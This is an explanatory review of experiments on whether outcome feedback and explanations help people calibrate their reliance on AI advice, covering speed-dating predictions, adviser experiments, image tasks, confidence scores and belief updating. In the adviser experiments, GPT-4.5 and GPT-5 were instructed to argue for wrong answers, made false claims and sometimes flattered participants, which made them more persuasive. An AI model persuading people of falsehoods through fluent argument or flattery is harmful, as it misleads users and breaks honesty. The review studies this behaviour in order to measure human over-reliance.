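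The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether the poor ones did harm or merely failed to help. Participants with poor heatmaps predicted the AI's outputs barely better than by guessing, but even after 20 rounds of feedback during training, they often failed to notice how little they had learned. After the test, 40% of those whose heatmaps had 70% overlap and 37% of those with 55% overlap agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with fully correct heatmaps.

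## Experiments that assign feedback at random

By assigning both feedback and explanations at random, researchers can calculate an interaction:

interaction = effect of explanations with feedback − effect of explanations without feedback.

If feedback makes explanations useful, the interaction between feedback and explanations should be positive. It is about 0.5 in units of g based on the estimates from the 74 studies, but those estimates come from different studies with different tasks. Two sets of experiments come closer to a direct test. The speed-dating study combined feedback with ordinary explanations from a single AI. A newer set of experiments varied how often the AI had been right and whether it argued for its answer or merely stated it.

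### Second dates, with and without the outcome

*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) is the preprint of the paper that Ahn and colleagues presented at a conference in 2024. It reports two runs of the speed-dating experiment, with 800 people from the recruitment site Amazon Mechanical Turk and 711 from a similar site, Prolific. Each participant judged ten couples after two practice ones. The researchers expected feedback to increase reliance most among people without explanations, as it would if feedback and explanations could partly replace each other.

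The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the effects on weight of advice, in standard deviations.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 0.16 to 0.44 | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| Chart for the whole model | 0.01 to 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.26 |
| Chart for the particular couple | −0.004 to 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.30 |
| Interaction of feedback and whole-model chart | −0.24 to 0.16 | −0.29 to 0.19 |
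| Interaction of feedback and couple chart | −0.17 to 0.23 | −0.39 to 0.08 |

Feedback increased reliance in both experiments, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The charts may have increased it slightly, but this result was unreliable and depended on the experiment, the chart and the cutoff for excluding first estimates that were close to the AI's prediction. Neither chart clearly changed the effect of feedback. Participants in nearly every group rated the AI as easy to understand, so confusion probably doesn't explain the charts' weak effect.

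The next table shows how people's errors changed after they saw the AI's prediction. The error is the distance between a person's estimate and the outcome, which counts as 100% if the couple had a second date and 0% if not. The table covers about 9,400 of some 15,100 estimates because it leaves out cases where the first estimate was already close to the AI's prediction.

| Feedback | Explanation | Overall change in error | Estimates that improved | Estimates that got worse | Unchanged |
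|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | −14.6% | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| No | Whole model | −17.0% | 59% | 24% | 17% |
| No | Particular couple | −15.8% | 59% | 24% | 17% |
| Yes | None | −18.5% | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| Yes | Whole model | −22.1% | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| Yes | Particular couple | −21.4% | 59% | 22% | 19% |

Without feedback, errors fell by 2.4 points more with the whole-model chart than with no chart, and by 1.2 points more with the couple chart. With feedback, these differences were 3.6 and 2.9 points. Feedback therefore increased the apparent benefit of the whole-model chart by 1.2 points and of the couple chart by 1.7 points, but these increases could easily be due to chance.

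The table also suggests that feedback did not help people choose when to follow the AI. In all six groups, 71% to 73% of the estimates that people changed got closer to the outcome. Feedback mainly made the changes larger. When estimates improved, the error fell by 31% to 35% without feedback and by 43% to 47% with it. When estimates got worse, the error rose by 61% to 68% without feedback and by 71% to 74% with it.

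### Lower error without better judgement

Feedback reduced the average error in the first experiment, but the reduction in the second was smaller and not statistically significant. Even the first result is weak evidence that people got better at judging couples, because of how the researchers measured error. If a couple has a probability *p* of a second date and someone estimates *q*, then

expected error = *p* × (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*) × *q*.

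If *p* is 0.3, someone who correctly estimates 30% has an expected error of 0.42, while someone who says 0% has an expected error of 0.30. People can therefore lower their error by making more extreme estimates, even if they have learned nothing about the couples.

Squaring the error removes this advantage, because the expected squared error is 0.21 for the correct estimate and 0.30 for an estimate of 0%. Participants' pay also depended on squared error, rising by up to 50 cents per couple as the error fell. With both experiments combined, feedback had no detectable effect on squared error (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.08 standard deviations).

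This fits with another result Ahn and colleagues report in the supplement, that feedback led people to make more extreme estimates. Some moved further from the AI's prediction, and others went past it.

Ahn and colleagues had planned to use a measure closer to discrimination between couples, the probability that a participant gives a higher estimate to a couple who had a second date than to one who did not. Feedback appeared to improve this measure in the first experiment and worsen it in the second, and the combined effect was close to zero. They replaced the measure because ten couples were too few to measure each person's accuracy reliably. That concern is reasonable, but there is still little evidence that feedback improved people's judgement, and much stronger evidence that it increased their reliance on the AI.

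### When following the AI made things worse

People who received feedback gave the AI less weight if following it had made their previous estimate worse (95% confidence interval for the effect: −0.30 to −0.09). People without feedback, who could not know that their estimate had become worse, showed no such drop (−0.07 to 0.12). Those with feedback also made larger errors on the next couple after the AI had made their estimate worse. This analysis was exploratory, and it relates reliance to the size of the AI's advantage or disadvantage, not just to whether the AI did harm.

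This reaction is understandable, but it tends to make participants less accurate, because the AI was more accurate than they were on average. A single outcome is also weak evidence about whether a probability was right. Suppose the AI correctly gives a couple a 30% chance of a second date, and a participant lowers their estimate from 60% to 30%. In three out of ten such cases, the couple will have a second date, and the participant's original estimate will have been closer to the outcome even though the AI's estimate was correct.

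### What ten couples could reveal

The AI was about 79% accurate, so a typical set of ten couples would include about two of its mistakes. People may learn from ten cases that the AI is usually right, but two mistakes are hardly enough to show them what the couple charts look like when it is wrong. The experiments therefore test whether feedback makes these explanations useful within ten cases, and provide little evidence about what people might learn over hundreds.

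All participants also used the same AI. Following it usually helped, so the experiments cannot show whether feedback taught people how accurate the AI was or only made them more willing to follow it. Researchers would have to include a less accurate AI to tell these apart.

Even with 1,511 participants, the experiments could have missed a meaningful interaction. On squared error, the combined results are consistent with an extra benefit of up to about 0.16 standard deviations when a chart comes with feedback. That standard deviation is for single estimates, whereas g usually uses the standard deviation of people's average scores, which is smaller. If a person's errors on different couples are unrelated, the standard deviation of an average over ten couples is about a third of that for a single estimate, so the same benefit could be a g of about 0.5. The 74 studies imply an interaction of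 roughly that size, so the speed-dating results make it less likely but do not rule it out.

### Advisers with good and bad records

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied the AI's accuracy. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They got 49% right, about the same as guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims.

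The adviser argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions, depending on the group. The student had earlier answered these questions with confidence, two correctly and two incorrectly. After each conversation, the student answered again and saw the correct answer. The student had been unsure about the fifth question, on which the adviser always argued against the student's answer and was right about half the time.

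The second experiment repeated this with 128 students but without feedback. The table shows how many students switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, students were much less likely to follow an adviser that had been wrong every time, while without it they followed all three advisers about equally. People can sometimes judge an adviser by whether it agrees with answers they are confident in, but these students could not, because every adviser agreed with exactly two of the four such answers.

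Feedback did not fully protect students from the bad adviser. The adviser that had given four wrong answers out of four still persuaded 61% to switch, even though students who had dealt with it rated its reliability at only 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because they were so unsure of their first answers.

Feedback apparently did not help students tell the adviser's right answers from its wrong ones. The adviser's last answer could be either, and with feedback it persuaded 82% of students when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference was not significant without feedback either. After four rounds of feedback, students had learned something about the adviser but still could not judge whether its next answer was right. Their accuracy on the last question was 51% before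 the conversation and 47% after it.

### A reliable adviser makes a mistake

The first two experiments took place at different times, so differences between the students could have affected the comparison. In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to an adviser that was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all of them. They also randomly assigned students to a conversation or a hint, which was a single message that gave an answer without reasons.

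The researchers also changed the last question. For each student, they used the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Average confidence in these answers was 95%. The adviser always disagreed with the student's answer, so its advice on this question was always wrong. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

| Form of advice | Adviser's record | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
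|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | All right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation | All wrong | 21% | 48% |
| Hint | All right | 25% | 19% |
| Hint | All wrong | 6% | 16% |

In conversation, feedback reduced the share of students who followed the bad adviser from 48% to 21%, but increased the share who followed the good one from 38% to 67%. With about 50 students in each group, neither change is likely to be due to chance. With the two advisers weighted equally, the share of students misled into giving up a right answer was almost the same with feedback (44%) as without it (43%).

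This result is consistent with students having learned the adviser's track record but not how to verify its answer. If they had learned to spot false arguments, fewer of them should have followed either adviser. The second experiment could not show the harm of trusting a good record so clearly, because about 90% of students followed every adviser even without feedback, so feedback could not raise that share much.

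Deferring to the good adviser was sensible given what students had seen, although the researchers had set up the experiment so that it would turn out badly. If every level of accuracy seems equally likely at first, the best estimate of an adviser's accuracy after four right answers out of four is (4 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 83%. Students' own confidence was a poor guide by comparison. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and feedback on the first four questions showed students that two of their confident answers had been wrong.

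Outside the experiment, following the AI more often would usually lead to more right answers. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 disagreements, and feedback makes people 29 percentage points more likely to follow it whether or not it is right. They would adopt about 28 more right answers and one or two more wrong ones. Following the AI more often is most dangerous where a rare mistake would do great harm, or where a reliable AI becomes unreliable without people noticing.

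### Did conversation make feedback more useful?

The third experiment is also a rough test of whether feedback makes explanations useful, with a conversation in place of an explanation. Feedback increased the good adviser's advantage over the bad one by 56 points in conversation (from −10 to 46) and by 16 points with hints (from 3 to 19).

The three-way interaction was not statistically significant (p = 0.31), although the difference looks large. One reason is that Jones and colleagues compared odds instead of percentage points. Few people followed the hints, so a rise from 6% to 25% is a large change in odds.

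The estimate, 1.09 on the log-odds scale, was also very imprecise. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval from about −1.0 to 3.2. The factor by which feedback multiplies the ratio of the two advisers' odds would be about 25 times as large in conversation as with hints at the top of that range, and about a third as large at the bottom. The effect on a secondary measure, the change in people's confidence, was larger in conversation, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

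Jones and colleagues consider the result consistent with people simply learning how reliable the adviser's answers are, with or without arguments. That may be true, and feedback clearly had an effect in the hint groups, which saw no arguments. But the data are too imprecise to rule out that conversation adds to this learning. A positive interaction would also not mean better decisions here, because greater trust in the good adviser made students more likely to accept its mistake.

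### Verifying an answer without learning the record

Feedback did not teach people to verify answers, but conversation sometimes helped them do so. Jones and colleagues combined cases from all four of their experiments in which the AI's earlier record was unrelated to whether its answer was right. When the AI disagreed with people, it persuaded 81% of them if it was right and 71% if it was wrong.

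The difference was larger when people had been more confident. At 50% confidence, a right answer was only about 1 percentage point more persuasive than a wrong one, compared with about 17 points at 90% confidence. Most of this increase came from people whose first answer was right, who were much harder to persuade when they were more confident. They could probably compare the AI's argument with things they already knew. The AI's behaviour may also explain part of the difference, since it occasionally abandoned a false answer during the conversation but almost never a true one.

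On the first four questions of the third experiment, when students without feedback disagreed with the AI in conversation, they followed 81% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. With bare hints, they followed 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. This suggests that they used the conversation to judge the answer. The comparison is imperfect because each student had an adviser that was always right or always wrong, and the gap between right and wrong answers was small on the first question.

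Yet these students did not become more cautious about the bad adviser. On the last question, 48% of them followed it, compared with 38% for the good adviser. They had often rejected its false answers without concluding that it was unreliable. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but still need feedback confirming it before they count the disagreement against the adviser.

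People can therefore learn an adviser's track record without verifying its answers, and vice versa. Participants who received feedback learned which advisers to trust, but this did not help them when a good adviser was wrong. Participants without feedback could resist some false arguments, but did not take those arguments into account when judging the adviser.

### When a good record is not enough

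In the fourth experiment, everyone got feedback, and the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. Either two or all four of the adviser's first four answers were correct. The researchers also changed the last question so that the adviser could be right or wrong on a question people felt confident about.

GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The assignment was not fully random, because nearly half of the people in the GPT-5 group were supposed to talk to a person but had no available partner. Leaving them out did not change the conclusion.

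A perfect record helped human advisers surprisingly little, given that it had helped even bare hints in the third experiment. The reasons the advisers gave may have weakened its effect. They had to argue for an assigned answer, often without knowing why it was right, and one said that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. When their answer was true, they still made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

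The main reason seems less likely to be that people expect machines to be more consistent than humans, because about half of those with human advisers thought they were talking to an AI, and they were no easier to persuade than the others. If poor arguments are the reason, explanations can affect how much credit people give a track record, even when feedback has shown every earlier answer to be right. An experiment could test this by giving advisers the same record and varying only the quality of their reasons.

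GPT-5 was also more persuasive when its last answer was right (78%) than when it was wrong (63%), though this difference was not quite significant. The gap was larger for human advisers (65% when right and 33% when wrong). People might therefore find it harder to spot errors in a fluent AI's arguments than in another person's, but the difference between the two gaps was not significant.

### How the two sets of experiments fit together

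In both sets of experiments, feedback moved people's reliance on the AI closer to what its record justified. The speed-dating AI was better than the participants, and feedback made them follow it more. That study could not rule out that feedback increases reliance whatever the AI's quality. The newer experiments make this unlikely, because their advisers had good or bad records and feedback made people follow the good ones more than the bad ones.

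These experiments provide less evidence about explanations. The speed-dating study tested ordinary feature charts and found no sign that feedback made them more useful. The conversations in the newer experiments contained explanations, but they were also attempts to persuade. Unlike a chart, the AI could answer objections, repeat itself and flatter people. Flattery in its first message was associated with greater success, though the researchers did not vary flattery at random. Comparing conversations with hints therefore cannot isolate the effect of the explanations.

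The speed-dating model made its own mistakes, while GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were instructed to defend wrong answers. A model that is wrong without being instructed to be might give weaker arguments or express more doubt, which could make its errors easier to notice. Participants in the newer experiments also had no financial reason to be accurate, while those in the speed-dating study earned more for better estimates.

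Neither set of experiments combined explanations whose features reliably indicated when the AI was wrong with enough trials for people to learn this. Feedback and explanations should complement each other most when both conditions are met.

### Predicting an AI's answers and failures

An older study, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), gave people many more trials. It used an AI that answers questions about images. Some participants predicted whether the AI would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. Each participant saw one question, such as "What room is this?", with 100 different images. Some received feedback on the first 50, and nobody received it on the last 50.

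The researchers tested three kinds of added information. Two were maps of the parts of the image that influenced the AI, one of which also marked the important words in the question. The third was a chart of the AI's confidence in its five most likely answers, without the answers themselves. The chart is not an explanation in the sense used here.

Feedback raised people's accuracy at predicting success or failure from 63% to about 76%, and their accuracy at predicting the exact answer from 21% to 51%. None of the added information made a significant difference to either task, with or without feedback.

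These results count against the idea that feedback makes explanations useful, but not decisively. Chandrasekaran and colleagues divided 280 people among two tasks and many combinations of feedback and explanation, so each group was small. They do not explicitly say that they assigned people at random. The confidence chart may also have contained little useful information, because a simple rule based on the AI's confidence in its top answer predicted its failures only 60% of the time. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

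It is also unclear how much feedback helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Each person saw only one question, so they could have learned that the AI was usually right or usually wrong on that question and predicted the same result for every image, without learning to tell which individual answers were right.

The other task gives better evidence that people learned about individual cases. With feedback, people predicted the AI's answers correctly 51% of the time, while always predicting its most common answer to each question would have been right 31% of the time. They must have noticed how its answers varied with the images. For instance, they learned that it was bad at counting people and relied on the general layout of the scene. However, nobody in this study had to decide whether to follow the AI.

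In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues asked people to decide how many loaves a bread shop should order each day. In 30 of the rounds, an AI recommended an amount, and people chose whether to follow it. One group saw only the recommendation, and three others also saw an explanation of the AI's purpose, its method or both. Another group saw the AI's total profit next to their own.

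| Shown with the recommendation | Share of recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| General information about AI | 45.2% |
| Its purpose | 46.5% |
| Its method | 39.9% |
| Its purpose and method | 35.7% |
| Its total profit | 48.2% |

Following the AI throughout would have raised profits by about 10% on average, so explaining its method seems to have led people away from good advice. The researchers suggest that people who knew the method thought they could do the calculation better themselves. People who saw the AI's profit did not rely on it significantly more than people who saw only its recommendation, but the researchers recruited the profit group four months after the others. No group saw both the profit and an explanation, so the study did not test whether feedback would have corrected the effect of the explanations.

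Feedback can improve case-by-case judgement in a task with no AI advice. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants saw pairs of texts and chose which one an AI had written. They were right 65.1% of the time with feedback and 55.4% without it. Several people without feedback were repeatedly wrong, probably because they kept using a bad strategy, and this pattern did not appear among those with feedback. These participants could apply what they learned from one pair to the next, just as people in the image study could use one image to predict the AI's answer on another. The five questions in the adviser experiments had much less in common, so knowing why one argument was false would have helped little with the next.

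## How reliance changes from one trial to the next

A single average for a whole session can hide what people learned. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and the accuracy of people using it rises steadily from 68% on the first trial to 80% on the last. Their average is 74%, so the study would report slightly negative synergy, even though they were outperforming the AI by the end.

Berger and colleagues found this kind of learning in their three trial-by-trial datasets when people had informative signals, but their article does not give the size of the effect or describe the signals. They add in their supplement that few of the 74 studies share the data needed to reconstruct the order of people's choices.

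### Learning what a confidence score means

A newer experiment shows how much people can learn from one very informative signal. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right on each of 50 trials. Participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI picked as having the most dots and its confidence, to the nearest 10%. They answered "Correct" or "Wrong" and immediately found out whether they were right.

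The task was a trick, because there were equal numbers of dots in each colour. Nobody could verify the AI's answer by looking, so participants could succeed only by learning how its confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time, so always or never trusting it would score 50%.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four kinds of AI. The table shows each AI's typical confidence when it was right and when it was wrong, and participants' accuracy at the start and end.

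| AI's confidence | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants improved in all four groups. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers early on but only 19% at the end, when they also accepted 92% of its right answers. They clearly got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, an improvement that did not appear in the speed-dating and adviser experiments.

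Every group received feedback, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Practice is an unlikely explanation for the improvement with the reversed AI, whose confident answers were usually wrong. Participants started below chance because they trusted those answers, and without feedback they would have had no reason to stop trusting them.

### A model of the learning

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model in which people translate the AI's stated confidence into their own estimate of how likely it is to be right. The translation is a straight line on the log-odds scale, where a probability *p* becomes ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). On this scale, 50% is 0, 70% is about 0.85 and 90% is about 2.20, while probabilities below 50% are negative. The line is

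log-odds that the AI is right = *b* + *w* × log-odds of its stated confidence.

Baseline trust, *b*, determines what the person believes when the AI reports 50% confidence. Sensitivity, *w*, is how strongly the person responds to differences in the AI's confidence. Someone with a *b* of 0 and a *w* of 1 takes the AI's confidence at face value. Someone with a *w* of 0 ignores it, and someone with a negative *w* trusts the AI less when it is more confident.

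After each trial, the person compares the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, with the probability they had expected:

prediction error = outcome − expected probability.

They then adjust both numbers:

new *b* = *b* + (learning rate for *b*) × error

new *w* = *w* + (learning rate for *w*) × error × log-odds of the stated confidence.

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which comes from research on Pavlovian conditioning. The last term in the second equation makes the update depend on the AI's reported confidence. If the AI reported 50% confidence, the term is zero, and the outcome changes only baseline trust. If it reported 10% and was right, the term is negative and sensitivity falls, as it should when an unconfident answer is correct. Each person has separate learning rates for *b* and *w*, and for when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

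An average participant starts with a *b* of 0.60 and a *w* of 0.69. If the overconfident AI reports 70% confidence, the participant's log-odds are 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.85 ≈ 1.18, so they think the AI is 77% likely to be right. If the AI is then wrong, the prediction error is 0 − 0.77 = −0.77.

When this AI was wrong, the learning rates averaged 0.46 for baseline trust (*b*) and 0.05 for sensitivity (*w*). Baseline trust therefore falls to 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.77 ≈ 0.25, and sensitivity falls only slightly, to 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.77 × 0.85 ≈ 0.66. Suppose the AI then reports 90% confidence and is right. When it was right, the average rates were 0.29 for *b* and 0.55 for *w*, so this outcome mostly raises sensitivity, to about 0.85. The person's beliefs change as follows.

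| | AI reports 50% | AI reports 70% | AI reports 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 65% | 77% | 89% |
| After an error at 70% confidence | 56% | 69% | 84% |
| After a right answer at 90% confidence | 57% | 73% | 90% |

After two trials, the person trusts the AI's very confident answers as much as before and its moderately confident answers less. This change is in the right direction, since the overconfident AI typically reported 50% confidence when it was wrong and 88% when it was right.

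By the end of the experiment, average sensitivity (*w*) to the standard, overconfident and underconfident AIs had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9. Baseline trust (*b*) fell to −1.9 for the overconfident AI and rose to 2.5 for the underconfident one. A person thinks the AI is equally likely to be right or wrong when the log-odds of its confidence equal −*b* ÷ *w*. Calculated from the average values, this threshold rose from about 30% confidence to 66% for the overconfident AI, close to the best possible threshold of 73%. For the underconfident AI, the threshold started at about 30%, which was already close to the best possible value, so participants improved mainly by responding more sharply to differences in confidence.

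Participants could have responded even more sharply. Given how the researchers generated the scores, an ideal observer would have had a sensitivity of about 8 and judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. But the model may understate what people knew. It assumes that someone who thinks the AI is 80% likely to be right will answer "Correct" 80% of the time, so it can't distinguish occasional careless answers from weak beliefs. The model's predictions matched 75% of participants' judgements.

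### When confidence means the opposite

The reversed AI was as informative as the standard one, and an ideal observer could have done equally well with both. But 44% of the people who had the reversed AI did not learn to use it, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers counted people as learners if they got more than 60% of the last 20 trials right.

That cutoff makes the figure approximate. A person who guesses has a 13% chance of getting at least 13 of 20 trials right and being counted as a learner. A person whose true accuracy is 70% has a 23% chance of falling short. The difference between the groups is still much too large to result from these errors.

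The non-learners began by trusting confident answers more, but by the end their average sensitivity to confidence was almost zero (0.01). On average, they seem to have stopped following the misleading signal without discovering that they could use it in reverse, although the researchers describe them as resistant to changing their initial beliefs. The learners reached a sensitivity of −2.15. They adjusted much faster, especially after the AI made a mistake, when their learning rate was 0.50 compared with 0.015 for non-learners.

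### Beliefs about how often the AI is right

In the dot experiment, researchers infer people's beliefs from their choices. Researchers can also ask people for their beliefs after every trial. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) did this with 240 people in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Participants did ten trials on each of three tasks, in random order, with a simulated AI. The AI was right 30% of the time at finding grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about images.

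On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time. When this estimate was 10 points higher, the odds of letting the AI answer were about 21% higher, holding self-confidence constant. When self-confidence was 10 points higher, the odds were about 14% lower, holding the estimate constant.

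Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who ended a task with a belief 10 points higher started the next one about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. But it seems at least partly reasonable, since an AI's performance on one task is some evidence about its performance on another. Participants were also told little about how one AI's abilities might vary.

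To judge whether people learned enough from each outcome, the researchers compared them with an ideal Bayesian learner. This learner's starting belief counts as if it came from a number of earlier answers, *S*. After *c* right answers and *f* wrong ones, the belief is

(*S* × starting belief + *c*) ÷ (*S* + *c* + *f*).

This is the Beta-Bernoulli model, which uses a beta distribution for the AI's unknown accuracy and a Bernoulli distribution for whether a single answer is right or wrong. Suppose someone starts with a belief of 0.70 and an *S* of 10, as if they had already seen the AI get seven out of ten answers right. After one error, their belief should fall to 7 ÷ 11, or 0.636. If the next answer is right, it should rise to 8 ÷ 12, or 0.667.

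A person with weaker initial beliefs should change their mind more. With an *S* of 1, the same error would lower the belief from 0.70 to 0.35. To estimate *S*, the researchers asked each person before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. When the replies did not give a usable estimate, the researchers generally set *S* to 10.

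On average, reported beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the Bayesian learner's. In the example, the reported belief would fall from 70% to about 67% after the error, while the Bayesian learner's would fall to about 64%.

### Most reports did not change at all

In *The Belief Update Gate*, the same researchers (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) looked again at all 7,200 trials and found that this average combined two very different kinds of response. They found that 67.3% of reported beliefs were exactly the same after feedback as before. They also calculated the slope of actual changes against Bayesian ones, where 1 means that beliefs changed by the Bayesian amount. It was 0.494 overall (95% confidence interval 0.405 to 0.586) but 0.949 (0.831 to 1.081) among the reports that changed.

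If a random third of reports had changed by roughly the Bayesian amount, the overall slope would have been about 0.31. The actual slope was higher because people were more likely to change their report when the outcome was further from what they expected. For instance, someone who gave the AI a 90% chance of being right was more likely to change their report after an error than after a right answer.

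A person's reported belief can stay the same while their actual belief changes, so reports alone don't show that people either ignore an outcome or learn from it almost perfectly. Suppose a person's belief moves half as far as the Bayesian learner's after each outcome, and they report it to the nearest 10%. If the AI makes two errors in a row, their report could stay the same after the first error and change only after the second, even though their belief changed both times.

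| | Start | After the first error | After the second error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learner | 70% | 63.6% | 58.3% |
| Person's private belief | 70% | 66.8% | 64.2% |
| Person's report | 70% | 70% | 60% |

After the first error, this person's report did not change, although their belief moved by 3 points. After the second, their report moved 10 points, nearly twice the Bayesian amount, although their belief moved less than 3. Rounding explains both differences. A slope near 1 among the reports that changed is therefore weak evidence that people learn like a Bayesian when they learn at all, because selecting those reports leaves out small changes in belief that people did not report. Biswas and colleagues make the same point, and add that people may also leave a slider where it is because they are tired or see no reason to report a small change.

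Rounding probably does not explain all of the unchanged reports. Some participants never changed their report within any task, even though they saw outcomes about as surprising as the others did. At the start of a task, their beliefs were off by an average of 30 percentage points, about the same as everyone else's. By the end, they were still off by 30 points, while the others were off by 21. Participants in this group could have learned a little without reporting it, but ten outcomes should have changed many of their beliefs by too much for rounding to hide.

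About 37% of reports changed on each of the first three trials, and 29% to 33% changed on later ones. A Bayesian learner would also make smaller changes later on, so the decline could have occurred even if people kept paying attention. With an *S* of 10, an outcome on the tenth trial would change the learner's estimate only a little over half as much as an equally surprising outcome on the first.

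The researchers also fitted 13 models to each person's ten reports on each task to try to infer how that person learned. A model in which beliefs never change fit best most often (36% of cases), followed by one in which people react differently to right and wrong answers (26%). But when the researchers simulated data from these two models, their method identified the first correctly only 60% of the time and the second only 40%. Ten trials are therefore enough to show that many reports don't change, but researchers can infer little from them about how a particular person learns.

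### How many trials feedback needs

How reliance changes from trial to trial depends on what people have to learn. People can detect large differences in overall accuracy almost at once. In the first adviser experiment by Jones and colleagues, the share of students who switched to the good adviser's answer when they disagreed with it rose from 80% on the first question to 95% on the fourth. For the adviser that was always wrong, the share fell from 56% to 35%. Students in the second experiment, who had no feedback, showed no systematic change. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations. Its participants also received no feedback and showed no overall learning.

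Estimating an AI's accuracy takes longer, even for an ideal learner. In the Beta-Bernoulli model, if the AI is right at its usual rate, the gap between belief and actual accuracy after *n* outcomes is

starting gap × *S* ÷ (*S* + *n*).

Someone who initially estimates the grammar AI's accuracy at 70%, when it is actually 30%, is off by 40 points. With an *S* of 10, the gap falls to 20 points after ten trials, 10 points after 30, and 5 points after 70. With an *S* of 2, it falls to about 7 points after ten trials. Feedback therefore changes firm opinions about AI slowly, and more slowly still if people react to each outcome less than they should.

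Learning which answers to trust can take far more trials, because people have to compare the AI's accuracy on different kinds of answer. Suppose an AI is right with probability *p* on one kind and *q* on another. To identify the more reliable kind about 95% of the time, a person who remembers every outcome needs roughly

2.7 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

outcomes of each kind. In the earlier example with cue A and cue B, where the AI was right 95% and 65% of the time, about ten of each were enough. With 80% and 70%, it would take about 100 of each, and with 75% and 70%, about 430.

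Few experiments come close to those numbers. In the 74 studies that Berger and colleagues re-analysed, a quarter of the effect sizes came from conditions with 15 trials or fewer, and three-quarters from conditions with 100 or fewer. Experiments this short can show that people fail to learn a subtle pattern within an hour, but someone who uses the same AI at work for a year might still learn it.

The dot experiment was much easier in this respect. The standard AI was right more than 99% of the time when it reported 70% confidence, and wrong more than 99% of the time when it reported 30%. Li and Steyvers chose such a strong signal to help people learn, but after 40 trials participants were still about 10 points below what an ideal observer could achieve. With a weaker signal, 50 trials might produce little visible improvement.

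### From confidence scores to explanations

Applying these results to explanations is an inference, because a confidence score is much simpler: a single number that most people correctly assume means more reliability when it is higher. An explanation may contain several features or a whole argument, and people first have to discover which part relates to whether the AI is right. Learning from explanations will therefore probably take more trials, unless the explanation lets people verify the answer directly.

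The reversed AI in the dot experiment may be the closest parallel to explanations with features that mean the opposite of what people expect. For example, an AI might give longer arguments when it is wrong. Many participants failed to learn one such reversal in 50 trials, even with immediate feedback and nothing else to attend to. But they had no knowledge of their own to compare with the AI's answers. People who know something about a task might notice sooner that a feature is misleading.

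*Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* (Jiang, Argote and Singh, 2025) provides some direct evidence on how people learn from an AI whose reasoning they can see. In the study, 288 participants predicted house prices with the help of different machine learning models. The paper distinguishes learning *from* an AI, which improves the predictions people make alone, from learning *about* an AI, which helps them judge how much weight to give its advice. For instance, a person might learn from a transparent model how much an extra bedroom adds to a price, and use this later without the model.

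Transparent models helped people learn from the AI, especially when the models used few features. But people learned more about the AI itself from black-box models, which do not show their reasoning, and from more complex transparent models. With these two kinds of model, people became less likely to underweight good advice, though this may only be because they relied on the AI more overall.

The best design depended on how good people were at the task. Less able participants did best with a transparent model of moderate complexity, from which they could learn something about house prices without discounting its advice too heavily. The most able participants did best with a black box, because they had less to learn about house prices and the black box reduced their stronger tendency to discount the AI.

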